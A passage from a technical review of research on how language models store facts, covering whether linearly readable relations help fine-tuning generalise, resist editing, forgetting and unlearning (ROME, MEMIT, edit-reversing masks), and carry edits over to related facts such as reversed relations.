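This wasn't guaranteed, because fine-tuning could change every weight in the network and might have used information that no linear probe can read. For most relations, it apparently used little such information. The correlations don't establish whether linearity itself is important. The relevant property might be that places in the same continent have similar representations, in which case a non-linear probe could predict generalisation equally well. In the error analysis, Mehri and Schütze tested a simple measure of similarity, the most common answer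 among a subject's five nearest neighbours, and found that it explained fewer errors than the probe.

The shared structure could also be a cue in the names rather than a stored fact. A model could group Munich with other German-looking names and learn the right animal without using anything it knows about continents. Such a cue could help both the probe and the fine-tuned model.

Earlier research on grammar proposed a similar idea. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) notes that models that represent linguistic features sometimes rely on superficial patterns instead when fine-tuned. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature depends on how easily a probe can extract it before fine-tuning and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of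 Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested the same idea for reinforcement learning. On this view, a model could group the places by continent or in many other ways, and high Pre-linearity makes it more likely to use continent.

### Memorised biographies that fine-tuning couldn't unlock

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with synthetic biographies are an important precedent because the researchers controlled all the training data. They tested which attributes a probe could recover from a person's name and whether the model could use those attributes after fine-tuning.

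They trained a model on the biographies of all the invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about only half of them, such as where each person was born. They tested it on the same questions about the other half.

| Biographies in the original training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
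| Five per person, same wording, sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five per person, different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, different wording, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

With a single fixed-order biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly and learned the answers for the people in the fine-tuning data, but it couldn't answer for anyone else. Birth dates were an exception, at 33% accuracy, probably because the date always came straight after the name. Even a larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times couldn't extract the facts.

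The success of fine-tuning closely followed the accuracy of the probe that saw only the person's name. In Mehri and Schütze's terms, the fixed-order facts were inert for question answering and the varied ones were active.

The two studies support each other because their weaknesses differ. Allen-Zhu and Li changed the training text and found that probe accuracy and extraction changed together, but they used small models and fictional people. Mehri and Schütze used real facts in ordinary pretrained models but could only observe how linear each relation already was. The tasks also differ, since the biography questions ask for the stored attribute itself, while the animal labels require the model to attach something new to it.

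### Facts that work in one format but not another

Allen-Zhu and Li also made the fixed-order biographies usable without rewriting them. When they mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the others correctly. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, studied the effect of mixing in three pretrained models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model either on biographies of 10,000 invented people and then on questions, or on both mixed together. Mixing improved accuracy on new questions by more than 38 percentage points, although both versions had stored the biographies equally well.

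Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on hidden states from questions and applied it to hidden states from biographies. In the Llama model trained on the biographies first, the probe could recover most facts from the biography but few from the question. So a fact can be linearly readable in one context and unavailable in another. It seems to help when both contexts lead to similar representations. For people's occupations, the two were similar enough in 76% of cases after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. The words expressing the relation also mattered, since a classifier given both those words and the name did much better than one given only the name.

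A fact can be active in one format and inert in another. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, testing each in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. Once the model could retrieve a fact in one format and was generally competent in a second, they expected it to retrieve the fact in the second as well. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, it did not do so on time. Facts that the model could first produce freely usually carried over to other formats, but facts it could at first only pick from a list often didn't. A recall score from a single prompt is therefore a limited measure of what a model knows, which may partly explain why recall predicts generalisation less well than Pre-linearity does.

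### Rote learning as a partial challenge

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a case in which facts learned by rote help a model learn something new, which would be surprising if only linearly readable facts could do so. They had models memorise 100 invented facts for each of five relations, always with a meaningless token between subject and object, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". Then they fine-tuned the models on 50 of these facts, phrased as an ordinary question, such as who someone's mother is.

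In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the average probability of the right object for the other 50 facts from 0.18 to 0.79. The pattern held in eight models. More rote learning also helped. For facts about authors, accuracy with the new question rose from 38% after three rounds of memorisation to 100% after 20. The method failed when the models had memorised subjects and objects without the token between them.

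The result shows that models can sometimes use facts they learned by rote. It challenges Mehri and Schütze's main finding less, because Wu and colleagues asked for the same facts in new words. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure how linear the facts were. Their format may also avoid the problem with fixed-order biographies. Each fact stands alone next to its subject, so the model can't predict the object from earlier sentences.

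*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable effect in a two-layer model trained on artificial facts about 256 subjects. At first the model couldn't infer from a few examples which attribute to supply. Fine-tuning on half of the subjects taught it to do so for the rest. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model a new way to access stored facts, and that this works for the other subjects because the model links every subject to its attributes in the same way. The same explanation would fit the crab experiment, where fine-tuning would connect a common structure for continents to the animals.

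If a relation has no linear structure, learning some of its facts should help little with the others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do. Each identifier belongs to one term, so knowing others gives little help. Among terms that were left out of the fine-tuning data and that the model had initially got wrong, it learned the right identifier for only 5.8%. Prior recall predicted these successes, which were mostly terms whose identifier the model had occasionally produced before fine-tuning, when the researchers sampled its answers with a lot of randomness.

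### Limits of the evidence

No one seems to have replicated Mehri and Schütze's study yet. The study also requires at least five subjects per answer, which excludes countries' capitals and companies' chief executives, two relations central to the debate about linearity. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a model could build on what it knows about chief executives.

The experiment concerns how models learn new relations built on old ones. The researchers measured recall only before fine-tuning, so we don't know whether a model that has learned about the crab can still recall that Paris is in Europe. A model could easily forget a fact during fine-tuning even if it can easily learn new relations from that fact.

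They also did not change how linear a relation was. One could test whether linearity causes generalisation by using the small networks of Ravfogel and colleagues. Some of these networks had learned subject vectors that were linearly readable, while others had fixed random ones. Fine-tuning both kinds on relabelled attributes would show whether this difference affects new learning when recall is equal.

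Even this wouldn't isolate linearity, because random vectors contain no information about the attributes in any form. The experiment would also need a third group of networks, with vectors that contain the information non-linearly. For example, two coordinates could have the same sign for trumpeters, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite signs for guitarists, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear classifier can separate trumpeters from guitarists here, but a small non-linear network can. If fine-tuning generalised equally well from these vectors, it would matter only that the subject representation contains the information, whether linearly or not.

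## Are linearly readable facts harder to overwrite?

No published study appears to have tested whether facts from more linear relations are harder to edit, forget or unlearn. One experiment on damaged weights comes close to testing this, and the rest of the evidence is indirect. Much of it concerns how often a fact appears in the training text, which tends to correlate with linearity but is a separate property.

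In theory, linearity could make a fact either harder or easier to overwrite. If a relation is linear, many facts share the same mechanism for reading out the answer, and this mechanism might survive damage that destroys a fact with weights of its own. But a linear relation also gives an editor a simple way to change the answer, which is to shift the subject representation. The causality score measures how often this works, so a high score might mean that the fact is easier to overwrite.

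It also matters what "overwritten" means. Three outcomes are easy to confuse:

- The answer changes: the model gives the new object when asked.
- The old fact remains readable: the model gives the new object, but a probe, a lens or another prompt still recovers the old one.
- The old fact is gone: nothing recovers it.

It is hard to show that a fact is gone, because a readout can fail even when the model still stores the fact. This could bias comparisons between relations. Even in an unedited model, a linear map recovers many countries' capitals but almost no chief executives. If someone overwrote both kinds of fact and then searched for the old answers with linear maps, the capitals would seem to survive more often, even if both had survived equally well.

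### The nearest thing to a direct test

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wanted to stop models from reciting memorised text. They split MLP weight matrices in OLMo-2 7B into components, each pairing one input direction with one output direction, and estimated the curvature of each component:

curvature = λ × μ

Here μ measures how strongly the layer's inputs vary along the input direction, and λ measures how strongly the gradients vary along the output direction. Curvature is high when a small change to the component would, on average, greatly affect the model's predictions. Because this average covers all the texts, curvature is high for components the model uses on many different texts and low for those that matter on only a few.

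They then deleted the low-curvature components from layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The model lost nearly all its ability to recite memorised passages. It kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 74–86% on questions it had to answer from its own knowledge.

The damage varied widely among the factual relations in the 47-relation dataset. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. Accuracy on countries' largest cities and on the bands singers lead changed by a few points at most.

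The paper presents this as an effect of frequency, but a footnote explains that the relations are ordered by how readily they form linear structure, using results from the earlier study by Merullo, Smith and colleagues. The plot therefore also shows damage against linearity, and the least linear relations were damaged far more than the most linear ones. We would expect this if linear relations depend on widely shared weights.

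This is only weak evidence that linearity itself protects facts. The researchers didn't report a correlation or separate linearity from frequency. The ordering came from the first OLMo model, which was trained on different text from the model they damaged. They also removed weights without targeting any fact, which differs from replacing one answer with another. They measured only accuracy on these relations, so the lost answers might still have been readable from earlier layers.

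### Contradicting a fact in the prompt

The mildest way to overwrite a fact is to contradict it in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so they still store the old fact, but the model's answer may change.

Hernandez and colleagues studied this with a tool they call the attribute lens. It takes any hidden state h, applies the LRE for one relation, and decodes the result into tokens:

attribute lens(h) = D(LRE(h))

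The lens shows which sport the hidden state points to with the LRE for sports, and a university with the LRE for universities. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate this with Bill Bradley, an American senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton.

The researchers built two sets of 11,891 prompts from facts that GPT-J would otherwise have completed correctly. Each prompt in the first set states a falsehood twice, as in the earlier example about England and Oslo. Each prompt in the second set states it once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". In both sets, they applied the lens at the last mention of the subject.

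| Prompt | True answer first, GPT-J | True answer first, lens | True answer in top three, GPT-J | True answer in top three, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Falsehood, then "Repeat exactly" | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

In most cases, then, the answer changed while the old fact remained readable. The true answer often ranked high in GPT-J's own output too. It ranked second about 31% of the time when the prompt stated the falsehood twice.

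In the remaining cases, we can't tell whether the lens missed the true answer because the false statement altered the representation of England or because the linear map didn't work for that fact in the first place. The table also pools the relations, so it doesn't show whether GPT-J was more likely to repeat a falsehood about a non-linear relation than about a linear one.

### Frequent facts resist contradiction

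*LMEnt* tested which facts are easiest to override, using a model with a billion parameters trained only on Wikipedia. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly at some point in training and chose up to 50 false answers for each. They edited a fact by stating a false answer in the prompt, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The edit succeeded if the model continued with "Rome".

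Success was higher when the subject and true answer had appeared together in no more than 10 training steps than when they had appeared together in at least 100. Every false answer had also appeared with its subject somewhere in Wikipedia, and success was higher when that had happened rarely. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a familiar pairing to seem more plausible. Perhaps the model already connects the subject and false answer through some other relation, which interferes.

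The resistance developed during training. At the first checkpoint, between 58% and 78% of edits succeeded, depending on the group. After about one pass through the text, strongly associated facts had become hard to edit. Facts that the model repeatedly got right and then wrong during training were easier to change at the end, which suggests that an unstable history is itself a sign that a fact is easier to overwrite.

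This seems to offer a quick answer to the question of this section. Facts that appear often in training tend to belong to more linear relations, and they also resist contradiction, so linear facts should resist contradiction. But this doesn't follow, because correlations don't chain together in this way. Suppose linearity has a correlation of a with frequency, and frequency has a correlation of b with resistance. The correlation between linearity and resistance can then be anywhere in the range

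a b ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Merullo, Smith and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between co-occurrence and causality. If we use this value for a and assume that b is 0.5, the range runs from −0.09 to 0.91. If we instead use the correlation of 0.46 that Rohweder and colleagues found for faithfulness, it runs from −0.54 to almost 1. Even a clearly positive correlation could come entirely from frequency.

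*LMEnt* also compared individual facts. A relation's linearity score can't explain differences between facts within that relation, such as why France's capital is harder to overwrite than the capital of a little-known country.

### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Knowledge editing is meant to outlast a single conversation, unlike contradicting a fact in the prompt. Two of the best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, do this by changing MLP weights. *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda et al., 2025) gives a compact account of ROME.

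The last step of an MLP is a matrix multiplication. ROME treats this matrix, W₂, as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. One vector in each pair is a key, k, which the earlier part of the MLP computes at the subject's last token. The other is a value, v, which the MLP adds to the hidden state:

W₂ k ≈ v

To change the instrument that Miles Davis played, ROME first finds a new value, v\*, that makes the model answer "piano". It then changes W₂ so that Davis's key, k\*, returns this value:

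new W₂ = W₂ + (v\* − W₂ k\*) (C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

If we multiply the new matrix by k\*, the fraction cancels and the result is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by the same vector multiplied by

(k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The matrix C records how keys are usually distributed. Its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share, so the edit acts mainly on what is distinctive about Davis. Suppose, for simplicity, that C is the identity matrix, Davis's key is (1, 0), and Louis Armstrong's is (0.2, 1). The fraction for Armstrong is 0.2, so his output moves a fifth as much as Davis's, which is probably too little to change the model's answer about him.

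MEMIT solves the same kind of problem for many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, write the shared goal of most such methods as choosing a change Δ that minimises

sum over edited facts of |(W + Δ) kᵢ − mᵢ| + λ × sum over other facts of |(W + Δ) kⱼ − mⱼ|

where each m is the vector that the layer should return. The first sum pushes the new facts in, and the second tries to leave everything else alone.

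### Two kinds of linearity

ROME's use of a linear memory doesn't imply that it works better on linear relations, because "linear" means different things in the two cases. W₂ is a matrix, so its part of the computation is linear for every fact, including who runs a company. A relation is linear if a single linear map takes the subject representation to the answer for all subjects, whereas ROME only has to make one key return one new value.

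ROME therefore doesn't need an LRE, and finds v\* by gradient descent. A good LRE might still make this step easier, because inverting it gives a direction in which to move the subject representation. If so, linear relations would be easier to edit, but nobody seems to have tried this.

Such a difference might be hard to detect, because edits nearly always succeed on the usual test. Takahashi and colleagues trained small models on artificial facts, and ROME made the new object the top answer more than 97% of the time in most settings. The edits nearly always preserved facts about other subjects but often changed other facts about the edited subject. If almost every edit works, linearity has little variation to explain. A better test might measure how much the weights have to change before the answer does, or how long the edit lasts.

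### Finding a fact doesn't tell us where to edit it

ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing. In this procedure, researchers corrupt the subject's name in the prompt, then restore individual hidden states to see which ones bring back the right answer. The layers where restoring a state works best seemed likely to be the best places to edit.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that they could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones that tracing pointed to. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. Knowing which layer had been edited predicted the edit's success far better than the tracing results did.

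We should be similarly careful about linearity, because the causality score, like causal tracing, comes from changing hidden states and not weights.

### One mask for thousands of edits

After ROME changes a model's answer, the model may still contain the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for it by trying to undo edits without knowing what the edits were.

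The researchers trained a mask that keeps some weights in an edited matrix and sets the others to zero. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the new one, while removing few weights and keeping the model's other behaviour close to the original model's. For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations. If every edit changed the model in its own way, a mask that worked on the first set should have failed on the second.

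It mostly succeeded. The table shows the results for edits not used to train the mask. An edit counts as reversed if the original answer is again more probable than the new one.

| Method | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Edits reversed | Model's original top answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
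| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, at most 7.2% of edited facts met this standard in any of the six settings. Applying the mask while ROME made new edits lowered ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%, so most edits seem to depend on the weights that the mask removes.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old facts instead of replacing them. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution to the new answer to about 35 times its normal size. Later attention layers then focused on this signal and suppressed the original answer, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. When the mask removed the extra attention, the old answer came back.

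There are two reasons for caution. First, ROME adds its change to the existing weights, so it isn't surprising that weakening the change brings back some of the old behaviour. Second, the original models gave the true answers low probabilities even before editing, averaging only 4.5% for GPT-2 XL and less than 0.01% for LLaMA. For many facts, "reversed" may only mean that one unlikely answer has again become more probable than another. The last column of the table is better evidence because it compares the model's top answers.

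Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) also find suppression across several editing methods, but they attribute more of it to the MLPs. They find that attention in the middle and late layers mainly promotes the new answer, while attention and MLPs together suppress the old one. In both accounts, the edited model has to suppress the old fact, which suggests that the edit did not erase it.

The results also provide weak evidence about linearity. The drop from 98% to 38% was consistent across the relation types Holmov and colleagues tested, which they take as a sign that ROME depends on a structure that isn't specific to any relation. If linearity strongly affected how edits work, we might expect larger differences between relations. But Holmov and colleagues didn't measure linearity, and ten relations from one dataset may not differ enough to reveal its effect.

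### Does an edit replace the fact at all?

Liu and colleagues question whether edited models really learn the new fact. One of their examples changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After the edit, the model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also answers "English" when the prompt ends in "is not".

They then edited the model with the negated sentence instead, that her mother tongue is *not* English. It still output "English" for both versions of the question. The edit seems to have linked "Darrieux" to "English" mostly regardless of the words between them. Liu and colleagues tested nine recent editing methods on four datasets, and all nine failed on negated questions. The methods also did much worse when the model had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false.

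They compare this to adversarial attacks, in which a change too small for people to notice makes a classifier mislabel an image. An attacker and an editor both look for the smallest change that produces a particular output, which may well be a shortcut. They argue that standard tests miss the problem because they include no questions for which the new object is the wrong answer.

Negation is difficult for language models in general, so the fairest comparison is with facts the same model learned in its original training. If the model also completes "The capital of France is not" with "Paris", the failure isn't specific to editing. This objection applies less to the true-or-false test.

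Whichever explanation is right, a high edit success rate shows only that the model's answer changes. Edits to linear and non-linear relations could succeed equally often even if the old facts were much easier to recover for the linear ones.

### What later training does to earlier facts

Most facts in a model will never be edited deliberately, but later training may overwrite them by accident. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another, and kept testing the earlier ones. One was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

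The experiment compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on all 20 facts, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier ones when every fact had been taught with repeated statements, compared with 46% when varied examples were used throughout.

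To test whether varied examples make a fact harder to overwrite, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the type of data separately for the original fact and the later ones. The table shows how many questions about the original fact the model still answered correctly.

| Original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
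| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples of the original fact made no clear difference, while varied examples of the later facts added almost 38 percentage points. In this experiment, whether a fact survived depended mainly on the later training. O'Neill and colleagues note that the repeated statements also changed the weights more, so the size of the later updates may explain part of the effect.

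This is indirect evidence against the idea that linearity protects facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies made people's attributes almost linearly readable from their names. If varied examples did the same here and linear readability protected a fact from later training, the bottom row of the table should have higher numbers than the top. But O'Neill and colleagues didn't measure linearity, and a few examples in fine-tuning may not have the same effect as varied text in pretraining.

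### Forgotten but not erased

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for traces of facts that the model could no longer use. They tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact and calculated how much of the original gain was left:

share retained = (final log-probability − log-probability before learning) / (log-probability just after learning − log-probability before learning)

For example, if the log-probability rises from −40 to −10 when the model learns the fact and later falls to −19.3, the share retained is 20.7 / 30, or 69%.

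The researchers ran the sequence of repeated statements three times with different random seeds. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact by the end. The median share retained in these cases was 69%. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. For example, when asked about zorvathine, the model might mention some other invention.

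So the answer changed and some trace of the old fact remained, but the fact itself may not have been readable. A sentence can become more probable without the model being able to produce the answer, and training on 20 odd statements might make other statements of the same kind more probable. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that anyone could recover the forgotten facts, for instance by decoding them from hidden states. It would be interesting to test whether a linear map could recover them, especially if the invented facts shared a few relations.

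Facts that researchers add by editing can fade in the same way. *ForgetBench* (2026) makes many edits in a row and checks how well the earlier ones hold up. In one of its tests on Llama-3 8B, the editing method UltraEdit scored 0.92 for edit success but 0.56 for retention, while AlphaEdit scored 0.78 and 0.37. MEMIT scored zero on both. Since the methods were applied to the same model, these differences show that resistance to overwriting depends at least partly on how a fact got into the weights.

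Frequency doesn't always protect facts from ordinary training either. The model in *LMEnt* forgot roughly 5% of the most frequent facts, perhaps partly because a model is more likely to learn frequent facts and can only forget what it has learned.

### Unlearning rare and common facts

The most direct evidence that frequent facts are hard to remove comes from unlearning, in which researchers train a model to stop producing certain information, such as someone's private details. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, compared common and rare facts. The training minimises

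forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss penalises the model for still giving the targeted answer, and the retain loss penalises it for getting worse at other material. The researchers tried three versions of the forget loss. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of the targeted answer. SimNPO also lowers it, using a loss adapted from preference training. Refusal training teaches the model to respond "I don't know".

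They first trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of invented people, showing one group's biographies ten times as often as another's. They then trained the models to unlearn an attribute, such as each person's employer, using only questions and answers. In the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a biography to continue, it still supplied the employer about 20 percentage points more often for the group shown more often in training.

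The two groups looked equally forgotten when judged by the questions alone. In the most extreme case, refusal training, the model learned to refuse the questions but still completed the biographies correctly at least 98% of the time for both groups, so the old facts remained readable. Larger models also retained more of the biographies after gradient ascent, which suggests that real erasure may become harder as models grow.

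Krishnan and colleagues then tested real facts in OLMo-7B, including the capitals of countries and who wrote particular books. They counted how often each subject and object appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the training text. The common facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. Rare facts disappeared faster and more completely. Common facts either remained easier to elicit with reworded questions or seemed to disappear, but even then the model could still identify the correct answer in true-or-false questions.

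For capitals, this is a frequency effect within a single relation, so a difference in relational linearity can't explain it. But the linear map that Rohweder and colleagues fitted for capitals worked better for well-known countries, so the frequent capitals may also be the most linearly readable.

A comparison across relations could separate the two explanations. Researchers could match capitals with facts from a less linear relation that appear equally often and that the model recalls equally well, then apply the same amount of unlearning to both. They could control frequency from the start by using the setup in *Behemoth* (2026), which tests editing and forgetting in models trained on synthetic triples. If the capitals still took longer to disappear from the model's answers to both direct and reworded questions, that would be the first good evidence that linearity itself makes a fact harder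 to overwrite.

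## When a fact is changed, do related facts change with it?

Suppose a model has learned that Anna's husband is Ben, and someone edits it so that her husband is David. David's wife should then be Anna, and Ben should no longer have a wife. Facts about Anna's daughter Emma may have to change too. Emma's father is probably David if the edit corrects a mistake about who Anna's husband was when Emma was born, but he is still Ben if the edit records a second marriage. The correct changes depend on rules as well as on the new fact, which is one reason most experiments on this question use artificial worlds with rules that the researchers wrote.

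In ordinary language models, editing one fact often fails to change related facts correctly. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for the changes an edit implies in related facts, and RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for them. According to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), editing methods typically changed the chosen fact more than 90% of the time but struggled to get half of the related facts right, even on the benchmark's simplest task.

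Later methods haven't solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of that name, tested 100 edits about well-known entities. Edited models correctly stated the facts that follow logically from an edit 19% of the time with MEMIT, 21% with AlphaEdit and 26% with SUIT. All three methods scored zero on one of the benchmark's two tests in which the model must combine the edited fact with another one.

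### The reversal curse

The simplest related fact is the same fact stated in reverse. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" may be unable to name the director when given the film. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse and usually summarise it as a model taught "A is B" failing to infer "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this shorthand can mislead, because the reverse of a fact uses the inverse relation, such as "wife" for "husband", and swapping the two names alone isn't always valid.

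*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training can cause the reversal curse. In its model, one block of weights maps A to B and another maps B to A. Training on forward statements (from A to B) updates the first block but leaves the second at zero.

Other kinds of training can fix the failure without connecting the two directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both directions and on others in only one, then tested them on the reverse of the one-direction facts. Models given ordinary next-token training scored close to 0%. Those trained with masked language modelling, which means filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, scored between 60% and 100% on three datasets. Those trained with a version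 for left-to-right models, which shows a passage with gaps followed by the full passage, scored between 17% and 99.5%. Accuracy dropped to 0% for both of these methods when the researchers never hid the name A.

Even in the models that succeeded, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the difference between two hidden states. In the left-to-right models, it couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the models probably stored two separate entries. If so, there is no reason to expect an edit to one to change the other, although they didn't test edits. Their classifier tests for a characteristic difference between two vectors, so it could miss a bilinear connection.

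### How one matrix can answer both questions

Take two couples, Anna and Ben, and Clara and David, and give each person a vector:

Anna = (1, 0)

Clara = (0, 1)

Ben = (1, 1)

David = (−1, 0)

Let M, the matrix for "husband", have the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The bilinear score sᵀ M o for Anna and Ben is (0, 1) · (1, 1) = 1, and for Anna and David it is (0, 1) · (−1, 0) = 0. The four scores are:

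| | Ben | David |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 |
| Clara | 0 | 1 |

Reading along a row gives a woman's husband, and reading down a column gives a man's wife. Both answers come from the same four numbers, so they can't contradict each other.

If we now change Anna's vector to (0, 1), her score becomes 0 with Ben and 1 with David, so her husband is now David. Because the reverse question uses the same matrix, David's column changes too, and Anna now counts as his wife although nobody edited that fact. But Clara still has a score of 1 with David, so she also still counts as his wife.

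With affine maps, the two questions use separate calculations:

Anna's husband: W s + b, where s is Anna's vector

David's wife: W′ d + b′, where d is David's vector

Changing Anna's vector can change the first answer, but it leaves d, W′ and b′ unchanged, so the model still gives Clara as David's wife. The LRE for "husband" can be perfect whether or not the two maps are inverses of each other. For many relations, an inverse can't exist because several subjects share an answer.

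### Families with missing parents

Kim and colleagues tested whether models that learn such a shared structure also handle edits better. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, described by eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half of the families, the training text contained all 36 facts about each family. For the rest, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which a model could work out from the others. For example, if Jacob's son is Dalton, Dalton's father must be Jacob.

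They trained 27 models from scratch, each with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters. The models differed only in their random seed and weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and so discourages solutions that need large weights. Every model with a weight decay below 1.0 did badly on the missing parents. Above that, some models failed while others got nearly all of them right.

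This is an easier test than the original reversal curse, because the 500 complete families show the model how parents and children correspond. But such examples aren't enough by themselves. The models with little weight decay were also trained on them, as were the models that failed after ordinary training in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments.

Kim and colleagues then looked for affine, translational and bilinear structure at each layer. For the affine probe they used the Jacobian method with ten examples per relation. They fitted the bilinear matrices by ridge regression on 125 families and tested them on 125 others. A probe that used the family and the relation but not the subject would score 33%, because each family has three possible husbands, three possible wives and so on.

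In a model that had inferred the parents, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9, while the affine and translational probes stayed near or below 33%. The translational probe worked only for the husband and wife relations. In a model that had failed to infer the parents, no probe did well on average.

The bilinear probe had far more data than the affine one, but raising the number of Jacobians to 500 didn't help the affine probe. A stronger objection is that the Jacobian method can miss linear structure, as it did for tense in Valer and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues didn't train an affine map directly on the hidden states, so they haven't ruled out that one would work.

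They also checked whether transposing a relation's bilinear matrix reverses the relation, and whether multiplying two matrices combines their relations. They transposed the matrices for spouses and siblings. "Brother" and "sister" are exact inverses here because every pair of siblings in these families is a boy and a girl. They also tested four products, including one that combines "son" and "sister" to find daughters. Accuracy on both kinds of test was high in the successful model, again in layers 6 to 9, but low at every layer of the failed model. The transpose tests didn't cover the relations between parents and children, which the models had to infer. A transposed "father" matrix would find both a man's son and his daughter, so it wouldn't exactly match either relation.

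### Editing a marriage

Kim and colleagues made 50 edits to each model. Each edit replaced someone's husband with another member of the same family. They made each edit by training the output matrix of a single MLP on one sentence stating the new fact, and repeated this for each of the 12 layers. They then asked the edited models for the new husband's wife, the children's father and the new husband's children.

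The edit nearly always succeeded, whether or not the model had the reversal curse. Related facts reliably changed correctly only in models without the curse, which also preserved unrelated facts better. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy accounted for 93.9% of the variation in how many related facts changed correctly.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the models had either failed at inferring parents or almost completely succeeded. If two groups differ on both measures, the correlation can be high even if the measures are unrelated within each group. Kim and colleagues also didn't change the bilinear structure directly, so whatever makes one random seed succeed and another fail could produce both the structure and the consistent edits.

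Edits carried over to related facts best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear structure is clearest. This is consistent with the structure causing edits to carry over. In the example with Anna, the edit changed her vector, and the model then applied the matrix to the new vector for both questions. An edit in a late layer would come too late to affect that calculation.

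The scoring also doesn't check that the old husband has lost his wife and children, only that the new husband has gained them. A model could pass and still be inconsistent, naming Anna as the wife of both Ben and David.

### What a small update can guarantee

Kim and colleagues studied particular edits in particular models. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) asked more generally what a model would have to be like for the right consequences to follow automatically from any small change to its weights. They call the belief that small changes work this way the linear propagation assumption.

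Let the score of a statement q be a measure of how strongly the model favours it, such as the log-probability of its answer. The gradient g(q) lists how fast this score changes as each weight changes. For a small change Δ to the weights,

change in score of q ≈ g(q) · Δ

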